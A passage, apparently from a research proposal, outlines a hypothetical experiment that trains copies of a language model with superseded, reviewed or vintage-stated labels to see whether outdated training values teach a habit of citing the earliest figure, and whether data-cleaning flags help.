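Researchers could then use reward training on questions about half of the rivers whose two values the model can recall. They would train one copy of the model with superseded labels, a second with reviewed values, a third with questions that state the vintage, and a fourth with distributions based on past revisions. Questions about the remaining rivers would show whether superseded labels had taught a general habit of giving the earliest figure. As a further check, researchers could supply estimates in the prompt and ask about real GDP releases from after the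 model's training data ended.

If flags before the number brought the provisional share close to 50 percent, developers would have a good reason to preserve them during cleaning. If the share stayed near 80 percent, keeping the flags would not be enough, and developers would probably do better to remove outdated copies.
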